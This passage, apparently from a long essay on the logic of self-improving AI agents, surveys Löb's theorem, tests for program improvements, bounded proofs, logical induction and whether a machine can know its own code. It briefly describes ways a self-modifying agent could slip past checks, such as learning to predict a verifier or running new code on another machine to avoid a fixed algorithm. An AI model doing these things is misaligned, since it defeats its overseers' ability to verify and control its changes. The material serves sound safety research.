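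A more basic criticism was that the model might have little to do with future AI. One commenter on the announcement thought it might be one of 10 billion equally likely models, and that someone worried about AI would do better to spread concern for global welfare. He compared the draft to a paper on how to stop the Chinese economy from changing in ways that made it shrink. The announcement acknowledges that a realistic AI would work very differently. It compares the draft to a description of perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess program, but someone who couldn't give even that would be confused about the game.

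Another way to avoid the obstacle is to leave one level of the agent's reasoning fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested that the learning algorithm could stay the same while whatever it learns becomes very powerful. The agent then doesn't have to certify a new version of the algorithm, and its designers can judge the existing one from outside. Demski replied that without understanding what an algorithm has learned, nobody can rule out that the learned part contains inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. The fixed part would also have to control what the agent builds elsewhere, since an agent that can't edit its own code might still write a new program and run it on another machine.

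Demski makes a related argument against relying on track records in *Abram Demski*, his profile for the research training programme MATS. He argues that intelligence makes observations harder to generalise, because an intelligent agent can break a pattern that has held reliably. That is a good reason to be careful with evidence about agents that might respond to being watched, but a proof about such an agent also needs assumptions about how it works, and those assumptions have to come from evidence.

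The two sides disagree more about what to study than about the mathematics. If an agent would really rewrite its own proof checker a billion times, the objection that small risks add up is hard to rebut. Much weaker assurances can be enough for an agent that changes rarely, under a fixed procedure that people can examine and reverse.

### A test for improvements

Developers usually judge a new version of a program by testing it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic test that receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, always stops, and accepts or rejects q. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and otherwise scores 0, including when it runs forever. The replacement q is an improvement if it scores higher than p. They prove that no such test accepts every improvement and rejects every other replacement.

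Let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that contains its own code and does the following on input 0:

- If V accepts q as a replacement for p, output 0.
- If V rejects q as a replacement for p, output 1.

If V accepts q, q scores 0, so V has accepted something that isn't an improvement. If V rejects q, q scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement. The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and can take a higher and a lower value.

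Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem. They add that an easier-looking task is impossible too. In this task, a search program receives the code that generates a list of proposals and must return one improvement whenever the list contains one, without having to judge every proposal. The first proposal can be a candidate that runs the search and outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if not, and every other proposal can be p itself. If the search picks the candidate, it has picked a program that scores 0. Otherwise, the candidate is an improvement that the search missed.

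Randomising the test doesn't help either. Suppose a randomised test accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3, and always stops, whatever the coin tosses. For a given p and q, it can then use only a limited number of tosses. A deterministic program could run the test on every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the test's exact probability of accepting, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be a perfect test, which the first theorem rules out. Keeping the test's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict the test from its past verdicts or from a reviewer's comments.

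These results are about the worst case. Either of the two guarantees is easy to meet alone, since a test can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. The theorems also don't cover a test that consults a person, because a person's answers need not come from a program that always stops.

### Time limits and drift

Exact testing becomes possible again if the developers fix limits in advance. Let a program now score 1 only if it outputs 1 within a million steps, and let the search look at no more than 100 proposals, allowing 1,000 steps to generate each. It can simulate everything within these limits in about 101 million steps, and it will find an improvement in the limited score if one of the 100 proposals is an improvement. The trick candidate no longer works. To learn the verdict on itself, it would have to run a search that includes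 a simulation of itself, and for the reason given in the section on the halting problem it couldn't finish in time. Moser and colleagues show that the limits may depend on the programs being compared, provided that the search can compute the limits before it starts. (They also checked the two impossibility theorems and this positive result in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.)

The guarantee covers only the limited score, which counts right answers that arrive within the time limit. This score can rise while the true score, which counts right answers however long they take, falls. Moser and colleagues prove this for any even number of tasks. In an example with six tasks, the right answer is always 1. The original program, p₀, gets all six right but always answers just too late. Each new version answers one more task correctly and immediately, but gets another wrong.

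| Version | Right and in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A test that perfectly tracks the measured score accepts all three changes. None of the programs refers to itself or tries to fool the test. The losses occur in the late answers, which the test doesn't cover.

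A test with a slightly longer time limit would have scored p₀ at 6 and p₁ at 5, and rejected the first change. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed limit for everyday testing and an occasional check with a larger one. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of checks. Real developers would also have to worry about goals that their tasks don't measure, which a longer time limit doesn't address.

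### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that switching to the new code will bring more expected utility than letting the old code continue searching.

Moser and colleagues count this as a test that never accepts a bad change but misses some good ones. Suppose the current program p runs forever on input 0 and the proposal q outputs 1. Then q is an improvement, but to prove it the machine has to prove that p never outputs 1. If a sound proof system could do this in every such case, we could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it never stops. So some improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because a programmer could add any finite list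 of them to the machine.

How much this matters depends on which improvements the machine misses. A programmer who replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one can often prove that the new one gives the same results in fewer steps. It is much harder to prove that a new way of learning will do better in a world the machine only partly understands.

The guarantee that the machine never accepts a bad change also depends on its proof system being sound, which the machine can't prove. This matters most when it considers rewriting its own proof searcher. If the new searcher's benefit comes from later changes it will make based on proofs not yet found, the machine has to show that those proofs can be relied on, which puts it in the same position as the agent at the reservoir.

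## Weaker kinds of self-certification that are possible

The agent at the reservoir wanted to prove in T that S's proofs in T are reliable, but Löb's theorem prevents this. It could settle for a weaker assurance by using another theory or one with less arithmetic, by covering only short proofs, or by accepting a high probability instead of a proof. Each option drops one of the assumptions behind the theorems of Gödel and Löb, and each has a drawback.

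### Certificates from a stronger theory

Gödel's second theorem allows one theory to prove another consistent. In the previous section's chain of successors, T₁ (PA plus its reflection principle) can certify PA, but certifying T₁ requires T₂, and so on. Anyone who doubts PA also has no reason to accept T₁'s certificate, because T₁ contains all of PA's axioms.

Turing studied these sequences in 1939. T_ω comes after T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and has the axioms of all of them. T_ω₊₁ adds the reflection principle for T_ω. Turing proved that if every whole number has a property R, and a program can check R for each number, then some version of T_ω₊₁ proves that every whole number has R. The versions differ because the reflection principle for T_ω refers to a particular program for listing T_ω's axioms, and many programs produce the same list.

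To see how this works, suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true, so every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let L be a program that lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and checks one more even number after each axiom. If L ever finds a counterexample to the conjecture, it also lists all the axioms of U, where U is everything on L's list plus the claim that this list is consistent. (Kleene's recursion theorem allows this circular definition.) Since the conjecture is true, L never finds a counterexample and simply lists the axioms of T_ω. But U proves the conjecture:

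1. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then L finds a counterexample and lists all of U's axioms.
2. One of U's axioms is that L's list is consistent. The list now includes U and is enough to verify the counterexample, so U plus "the conjecture is false" is consistent.
3. U plus "the conjecture is false" has therefore proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.
4. So U proves the conjecture.

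This doesn't help anyone who is unsure about the conjecture. If it were false, U would contain the claim of its own consistency and would be inconsistent. We can know that U is a harmless extension of T_ω only if we already know that the conjecture is true. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes the same feature in Solomon Feferman's 1962 work, which went much further.

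Turing had conjectured that his sequences would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman showed that they don't, but that they would if each step added a stronger principle called uniform reflection. For each formula φ(x), this principle adds the claim that φ(x) is true for every number x for which the theory proves φ(x). Pakhomov and colleagues work out how many steps this takes. If we choose the right description of the sequence, ω + 1 steps are enough to prove a true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …".

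Choosing the description is the hard part. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), uniform reflection proves every truth of arithmetic along some paths through the ordinals, but identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths. Feferman stressed that this limits what his result can tell us about knowledge.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

The logician Dan Willard dropped the assumption that the theory has enough arithmetic. Since 1993 he has described consistent theories that prove their own consistency. These theories can prove that 3 times 4 is 12, but they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

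Multiplication matters because it produces very large numbers in a few steps. If we start with 2 and square repeatedly, after 30 steps we get a number with more than 300 million digits, whereas doubling 30 times gives a number with only ten. The usual proof of Gödel's second theorem needs very large codes for proofs about other proofs. A theory that can't prove that such large numbers exist can't carry out that argument.

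In Willard's systems, the claim of consistency is itself an axiom, roughly "these axioms, including this one, don't prove 0 = 1". We could add such an axiom to any theory, which would then have a one-line proof of its own consistency. If we add it to PA, the result is inconsistent. Willard showed that a weak enough theory remains consistent, but his proof uses ordinary mathematics from outside the theory. An agent that used one of his systems would have no more reason to believe the certificate than any of its other axioms.

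The certificate also depends on what counts as a proof. In the systems that keep full addition, it covers proofs by semantic tableaux, a method that proves a sentence by splitting its denial into cases until every case contains a contradiction. The method doesn't allow a lemma to be proved once and reused, so its proofs can be enormously longer than ordinary ones. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that two of Willard's tableau systems become inconsistent if we add the assumption that every two numbers have a product. An agent using such a system therefore couldn't prove even that multiplying any price by any quantity gives a total cost.

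### Certificates for short proofs

An agent can keep all of PA if it asks only whether short proofs lead to a contradiction. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, it proves Con(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. But checking them one by one is infeasible even for small n, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols.

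Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs of Con(n) in the 1980s, with lengths that grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Tarski's theorem prevents T from defining truth for all its sentences at once, but a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, and T can define truth for those. T can then prove that every line of such a proof is true and that 0 = 1 isn't. Pudlák and Harvey Friedman also proved a lower bound on the length of proofs of Con(n), which *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives as n^ε for some fixed ε above zero.

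An agent can write these certificates in polynomial time, without searching for them. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a program that does this, and a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that the program always succeeds.

This changes the reservoir case, where S searched without limit. Suppose S now considers only proofs of at most n symbols. To approve S, the agent needs to know for each water level that if T proves O → D ("if S opens the valve, the town stays dry") in at most n symbols, then O → D is true. T proves every such claim. If a proof that short exists, T proves O → D itself, and if none exists, a proof in T can show this by ruling out every candidate.

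Pudlák's method gives a shorter proof than checking every candidate, which would repeat S's whole search. Let T′ be T plus the claim that O → D is false. By his method, T′ has a fairly short proof that no short proof in T′ ends in a contradiction. If T had a short proof of O → D, T′ would have a short proof of a contradiction. So T proves, without repeating the search, that if O → D is false then it has no short proof. This is equivalent to the claim the agent needs.

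The certificate, a proof of Con(n), may be much longer than the proofs it covers. Suppose certifying proofs of up to n symbols takes n² symbols. An agent that can handle proofs of a trillion symbols could then approve a successor with a limit of a million, which could approve one with a limit of a thousand. The limits would keep shrinking, much as the theories did in the descending chain of successors. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, say it is an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of only about n symbols.

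A similar certificate for a stronger theory may be too long to be practical. Let T⁺ be T plus the axiom that T is consistent. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) explains that Pudlák conjectured that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T⁺ is free of short contradictions. If T⁺ is consistent, a program can still find proofs of these statements in T by checking every candidate. But *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* shows that even T⁺ can't prove that any such program always succeeds. T⁺ can prove that statements like these are true if T proves them, so if it could also prove that the program always succeeds, it could prove its own consistency.

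### Consistency one proof at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks philosophers have drawn the wrong conclusion from Gödel's second theorem. In PA, a single sentence expresses the theory's consistency: "for every x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov argues that this sentence is stronger than what David Hilbert meant by consistency, which concerned only actual, finite proofs. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and none of these is the code of a real proof. Artemov therefore represents consistency as a scheme, with a separate sentence for each whole number n: "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1".

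PA proves each of these sentences, but Artemov asks for a single method that covers them all. His *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines a proof of a scheme as a selector together with a verifier. The selector is a program that, given any n, writes a proof in PA of the sentence for n. The verifier is a single proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. Artemov's selector measures the complexity of the formulas in a given proof, defines truth for formulas of that complexity, and shows that every line is true and that 0 = 1 isn't. He concludes that PA proves its own consistency and that this removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI.

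The verifier proves that, for every x, PA can prove that x isn't a proof of 0 = 1. To conclude that no x actually is a proof of 0 = 1, we would have to trust PA's proofs of these sentences, which brings back the reflection principle. Artemov answers that we can take the sentences one at a time. If t is a particular proof of F, PA can prove "if t is a proof of F, then F", because it can check t. That is correct, but we can already see whether a particular proof ends in 0 = 1 by looking at its last line.

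Artemov describes a selector that does little more than this. It checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof. If it is, the selector derives the required sentence from the contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, but the same trick would work for an inconsistent theory. Artemov rejects this selector because it doesn't come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. He points out that defenders of the usual view also have to exclude contrived formulas, such as Rosser's version of consistency. This is a fair reply, but it means the formal certificate isn't enough. Someone has to judge the argument behind it, and an agent that doubts its own reasoning can't settle the matter by checking the certificate.

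The method also has mathematical limits. Artemov reports that PA can't prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA) in this way, where Con(PA) is the usual sentence for PA's consistency. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, regards this as a firm upper limit on the programme, though the method works for some theories slightly stronger than PA. Gadsby also proved that if all the selector's proofs used the same finite set of PA's axioms, PA would prove Con(PA). Gödel's theorem rules that out, so the selector's proofs must use more and more axioms as the proofs it is given become more complicated.

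At the reservoir, the agent has to decide whether to trust proofs that S hasn't found yet, but Artemov's method helps only once a proof exists. An agent that stayed on and checked S's proof each morning could rely on that proof without certifying S in advance. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

T proves each claim about short proofs separately. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows when a single argument can cover every length limit. The notation □ₖφ(k) means that T has a proof of φ(k) with at most k symbols.

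If T proves that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for every k above some number, then T proves φ(k) in at most k symbols for every sufficiently large k.

An agent can trust its short proofs of φ(k) for every large limit k only if it can already prove φ(k) within that limit. If φ(k) is 0 = 1, this means that a consistent theory T can't prove in a single argument that, for every k, no proof of k symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction. An agent with a fixed limit avoids Löb's theorem for that limit, but the theorem applies again when the agent looks for a general reason to trust agents like itself.

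Critch assumed that if a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can verify this with a proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues require only that the verifying proof's length be at most a polynomial in ℓ, and they prove this for PA with two added symbols for actions. This is enough because the proofs that need verifying can be made much shorter than k. Writing k takes only about as many symbols as it has digits, and a polynomial in the number of digits is less than k once k is large enough. They checked their results in Lean, the proof-checking language that Moser and colleagues also used.

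The bounded theorem can also be used to show that programs will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that read each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When it plays a copy of itself, each copy's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. The proof system can easily prove that if there is a proof of at most k symbols that the copies cooperate, they do. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists when k is large enough, so both copies cooperate.

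Another of their programs, AntiBot, searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If it found one, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. Their proof system is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. A longer proof can show that the search fails by going through all of it. Proving that a search fails can require more symbols than the search allows, which is a problem for any agent whose plans depend on another program not finding something.

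### Probabilities in place of truth

Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate because of sentences like the liar, "this sentence is not true". In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

They add a symbol to the language that stands for a function P, which gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P itself. P has to be coherent, meaning that it obeys the usual laws of probability. It gives logical truths probability 1, for example, and the probability of φ is the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". P also satisfies this reflection principle for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

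If a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

P therefore describes its own probabilities to any accuracy short of perfect. Perfect accuracy is impossible because of sentences like G, which is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2". As with the contrarian program that consulted a reflective oracle, only 1/2 avoids a contradiction. If P(G) were lower, for example, the principle would require P to assign probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 1/2". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1. P therefore assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between any two limits on either side of 1/2, such as 0.499 and 0.501, but only probability 1/2 to P(G) being below 1/2.

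The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem, as the proof for reflective oracles does. No program can calculate P, even approximately. P gives probability 1 to everything the underlying theory proves and 0 to everything it refutes, so a program that calculated P to within 0.1 could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, another account of the draft, objected that the draft doesn't define P in the original language, and suspected that it brings in a second language from outside.

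The limit on self-certification applies here too. The reflection principle above lets P have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, but it is a fact about P that we state from outside. We might want P to believe the principle too, as a statement about all its own probabilities. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reports that P can be certain of its own coherence, but that no coherent P can assign positive probability to being coherent and also satisfying the reflection principle, when that principle is stated inside the language.

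### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction replaces exact probabilities with ones that a program can calculate and keep improving. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a sentence on a given day as the market price of a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, another program slowly works through the proofs of a theory such as PA and outputs theorems as it finds them.

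A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader could buy a share every day and, once the theorem had appeared, make 50 cents on each new share. Its possible losses would be limited, but its gains would keep growing. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed limit under any valuation of its shares that the announced theorems still allow, while its possible gains have no upper limit. A trader is efficient if the number of steps it takes to decide how to trade on day n is polynomial in n.

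Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market. Each day it combines a growing collection of traders into one large trader and works out how this trader would respond to different prices. It then uses Brouwer's theorem to find prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2 dollar on the first day, with this limit halving each day, for a total of less than one dollar. Brouwer's theorem applies because traders must change their orders continuously as prices change. They can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at an exact price, the kind of jump that left some agents in an earlier section without a correct forecast.

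These markets can also price sentences about their own prices. For each day n, take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Traders can profit by buying the sentence if its price is clearly below 80 cents, since it is then true, and by selling it if the price is clearly above, since it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 80 cents as n increases. They end up so close that efficient traders can't tell which side of 80 cents they will fall on. The market's forecasts are still reasonable on average, because about 80 per cent of the sentences can be true over a long enough run.

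A logical inductor also comes to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 0.95, its current probability for φ is at least about 0.95. This resembles "if I prove φ, then φ", but it concerns probabilities and holds only approximately. It also allows an exception for sentences that defeat their own forecasts, such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Conditional on the later probability being exactly 0.5, this sentence is false, so the inductor should give it a probability near 0. The theorem avoids this case by replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. Conditional only on the later probability being very close to 0.5, the inductor's current probability for the sentence is about 0.5.

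The result for consistency is similar to the one for short proofs. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor for PA assigns on day n a probability that approaches 1 as n increases to the claim that PA has no contradiction of f(n) symbols or fewer. But its probability for the claim that PA has no contradiction of any length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute that claim.

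### What a limit says about today

All these guarantees concern the long run. The inductor's prices for the 80-cent sentences approach 80 cents, but the theorem gives no day after which they are within one cent. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and say that it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how quickly it converges.

The weakness comes partly from the criterion. Suppose we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, such as pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent and a contradiction at 99 cents. Any one trader can make only a limited amount on those days, so the change can't turn limited gains into unlimited ones. The altered market is therefore still a logical inductor, and every theorem about the long run still applies to it.

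The guarantee of self-trust also holds only in the limit. On some early day, a logical inductor could think that its later self will be wrong about almost everything, or trust it completely without good reason. If the agent at the reservoir used such a market to decide whether to hand over to S tomorrow, the theorem wouldn't bound the error in today's prices. To find out how large the error could be, the agent would have to compare the market's past prices with sentences it has since settled, and judge whether tomorrow's question is similar enough for that record to apply.

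## Knowing one's own program and knowing that one is right

Löb's theorem applied to the agent at the reservoir because the agent knew which theory it reasoned in, and so could write a formula that described its own proofs. An idealized agent can know that everything it knows is true, or it can know exactly which program it is, but not both.

### Benacerraf's reply to Lucas

The idea comes from a dispute about whether people are machines. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that they aren't. Any consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a Gödel sentence it can't prove, and Lucas held that a person can see that this sentence is true. He concluded that, for every such machine, a person can prove something the machine can't.

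In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, Paul Benacerraf (1967) imagined a machine called Maud and asked what Lucas could do that she couldn't. Gödel's argument shows only that if Maud is consistent, then her Gödel sentence is true, and Maud can prove this conditional too. Lucas also needs to know her program before he can write the sentence down. If Maud is a black box, he may not be able to work out her program from her output. Benacerraf thought this problem might be even worse when the machine is oneself.

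He then rebuilt Lucas's argument as carefully as he could. Let p be a program that lists theorems. If a person can prove only truths, the following can't all hold:

- The person can prove that p's list includes basic arithmetic.
- The person can prove that everything on the list is something he can prove himself.
- The list includes everything he can prove.

Given the first two claims, he can prove that p's list is consistent. By the third, this result is on the list, so by Gödel's second theorem the list is inconsistent. Lucas would reject the third claim. Benacerraf pointed out that we could reject one of the others instead. He suggested that a person might be a machine with such a complicated program that "perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

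The third claim has to be true, but the person needn't know it. Suppose a reasoner of this kind finds a second computer running a readable copy of the reasoner's own program. Even if the reasoner never suspects that the two programs are the same, it can't prove both that the computer knows basic arithmetic and that the reasoner itself can prove everything the computer can.

Gödel had made a similar point in a 1951 lecture, which Koellner (2018) examines in detail in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Gödel allowed that some program might produce exactly the mathematics that people can prove. But if so, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct.

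Benacerraf was uneasy about his own premises. In an appendix he derived a contradiction from the principle that whatever he can prove is true, together with the assumption that he can prove whatever he has derived from that principle. The derivation is a version of the paradox of the knower and doesn't involve machines. Schwarz makes this a general objection to arguments like Lucas's, because they assume that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical beliefs.

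### How the contradiction arises

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt studied these questions in a system called epistemic arithmetic, which avoids that difficulty. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol K, where Kφ means that an idealized knower knows φ. K is an operator rather than a predicate, which rules out the knower sentence. The system's main assumptions, plus the assumption that the knower is a machine, are these:

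1. The knower knows logic and arithmetic, and whatever follows from what it knows.
2. Everything it knows is true (Kφ → φ).
3. It knows this about itself, for each sentence φ (K(Kφ → φ)).
4. Some program lists everything it knows and nothing else.

All four can be true together, and Samuel Alexander (2011) gives a short proof of this in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*. Reinhardt showed that the four become inconsistent if we add that the knower knows, of a particular program p, that p lists exactly what the knower knows.

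We can show why with a program e that takes a number n, runs p, and stops if p ever lists the sentence "program n runs forever on input n". Let R be the sentence "program e runs forever on input e".

1. Suppose R is false, so e stops on input e. Then p has listed R, so the knower knows R.
2. Whatever the knower knows is true, so R is true after all. The supposition was wrong, and R is true.
3. The knower can follow this reasoning. It knows logic and arithmetic, it knows that p lists only what it knows, and it knows that what it knows is true. So it knows R.
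4. Therefore p lists R, e stops on input e, and R is false.

Only step 3 uses the assumption that the knower knows that whatever it knows is true. Without that assumption, the argument ends at step 2, and R is a truth that the knower doesn't know.

Knowing p brings back the problem that Reinhardt avoided by making K an operator. "Program p lists the sentence with this code" is a formula about numbers, so the diagonal lemma applies to it, and the knower knows that it holds of exactly the sentences it knows. A knower that can't identify p has no formula that it knows to have this property, so it can know its own truthfulness despite Löb's theorem. Benacerraf had noticed that a machine that doesn't know its program could still "prove" its own consistency, as long as it didn't express the claim in arithmetic with its own proof predicate.

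### Knowing that one is some machine

Reinhardt also asked whether a weaker claim was consistent with his system. Let φ(x) be a formula with one gap, and let Wₑ be the set of inputs on which program e stops. The two claims differ only in the order of "there is" and "the knower knows":

- ∃e K∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ): there is a program that the knower knows to stop on exactly those x for which it knows φ(x).
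- K∃e ∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ): the knower knows that there is such a program.

Someone can likewise know that one of a hundred sealed boxes contains a prize without knowing which one. A knower that knows its own code can work out a suitable e for every φ, so the first claim stands for "I am a machine and I know which one", which the contradiction above rules out. The second stands for "I know I am a machine", which Reinhardt conjectured was consistent.

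Carlson (2000) proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. The proof is hard because the knower's knowledge includes claims about all of its knowledge, including those claims themselves. Carlson divided knowledge into stages, so that what the knower knows at one stage concerns only what it knows at earlier stages. He then showed that removing the stages causes no contradiction. Anderson's solution to the knower paradox also uses levels, but keeps them permanently.

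Carlson's proof needed difficult results about the ordinals. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2013) proves a weaker version by elementary methods. Roughly, a truthful knower stays truthful when we teach it that it is truthful, provided the rest of its knowledge is general enough. The knowledge that it has some code or other is general enough.

In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) objected that the view that we are machines has no content if we know nothing about what kind of machine we are. In Reinhardt's system the claim does have consequences. Let φ(x) mean "program x runs forever on input x". Carlson's knower knows that there is a program e that stops on exactly the inputs x for which the knower knows φ(x). The knower can repeat the first two steps of the argument about R, and so prove that there is a program that runs forever on its own number, although the knower will never know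 that it does. The knower can't reach a contradiction because it can't tell which program this is.

Koellner concludes that nobody can prove that people are not machines from assumptions like Reinhardt's, which seem to include everything that Lucas relied on. These results don't show that people are machines, either. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports the same pattern for a system that also has a truth predicate, where the knower can consistently know that it is a machine but not which machine it is.

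### Knowing exactly which machine one is

The other compromise is to give up the third assumption. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2014) uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a machine that does this.

For each number n, we can write down a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, some principles about knowledge, and the claim "I know φ if and only if program n lists φ" for every φ. We also add that the machine knows each of these axioms. The claim about program n is wrong for most values of n. But a program can list everything that follows from the axioms for a given n, so by Kleene's theorem there is some n for which program n produces exactly that list. If the machine knows exactly what is on this list, its claim about its own code is correct. Its other axioms are also correct, so everything it knows is true. We can prove from outside that everything the machine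 knows is true, but the machine can't know this about itself.

This construction is much easier than Carlson's. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the difference to Carlson's machines having to know their own truthfulness.

Alexander's machine would contradict itself if we added its own truthfulness to what it knows. By the argument above, it would then know R. It would also know that it knew R, infer that program n lists R, and conclude that R is false. As it stands, the machine knows that "I know φ" is equivalent to a formula about program n, so by Löb's theorem it knows "if I know φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already knows.

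Aldini, Fano and Graziani (2015), in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, look for an exception. Put in terms of stopping, their example is a program that stops on input n if the machine comes to know "program n stops on input n". Let H be the sentence that this program stops when run on its own number. H is true if and only if the machine knows H, and the machine can work this out from its code. So it does know that if it knows H, then H is true.

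They conclude that a machine that knows which universal Turing machine it is also knows its own factivity, that is, it knows that everything it knows is true. That conclusion is too broad, although they say elsewhere that the result covers a specific case, the sentence H. H is a version of Henkin's sentence, so by Löb's theorem the machine already knows H. The assurance about H therefore adds nothing, and it doesn't extend to sentences that the machine has yet to settle.

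A machine can know more about other machines. Alexander describes an endless series of machines, numbered from 0, in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine, itself included, and knows that all lower-numbered machines are truthful. Machine 5, for example, knows that machines 0 to 4 are truthful but does not know this about itself or machine 6. In another series, each machine knows that it and all lower-numbered machines are truthful. It knows the exact codes of only the lower-numbered machines, though it knows that every machine, itself included, has some code. If the machines also know some basic facts about ordinals, both series require an ordering with no infinite descent, as did the chains of successors that used weaker and weaker theories.

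### An agent with its code on file

These theorems allow A, the agent that accepts or refuses offers, to keep a readable file of its source code, since a program can contain its own description. They restrict a much stronger piece of knowledge, namely that this code generates exactly what A knows.

A would need good grounds for thinking that the file is accurate, because the computer might be running a newer version. The code alone also may not generate everything A knows. If A has a camera, some of its knowledge comes from the camera's images. Alexander notes that a machine's knowledge forms a computable list at least when nothing outside disturbs the machine. We could include a record of A's inputs with the program, but A would then have to know that the record was right too.

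Doubting that the file is complete doesn't necessarily let an agent escape this limit. The argument about R requires p to list everything the knower knows, but the knower only has to know that p lists nothing else. So if an idealized agent's file is complete, and the agent knows that the file generates only things it knows, it can't also know that everything it knows is true.

Whether an agent can know its own program and also know that it is always right depends on how it identifies the program. An idealized agent could know that a sealed file contains its code, and know that it is always right, much as Carlson's knower does. The description "the program in that file" doesn't specify the code, and Benacerraf's argument requires a description that does. Once the agent reads the file, it can no longer know both that it runs this code and that it is always right.

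The real A isn't a knower of this kind, because it only considers proofs of up to a million symbols and so doesn't know everything that follows from its axioms. Koellner stresses that it is unrealistic to assume an agent knows all of this, because most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. As with S's short proofs at the reservoir, A's theory T can prove, for each sentence φ, that if A finds a proof of φ, then φ is true, even though A knows its own code. But these proofs, the certificates, won't all be short. A few more lines would turn the certificate for R into a proof of R. If T is sound, A never finds a proof of R within its limit, so the certificate for R must be longer than that limit or very nearly as long.

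### From knowledge to fallible belief

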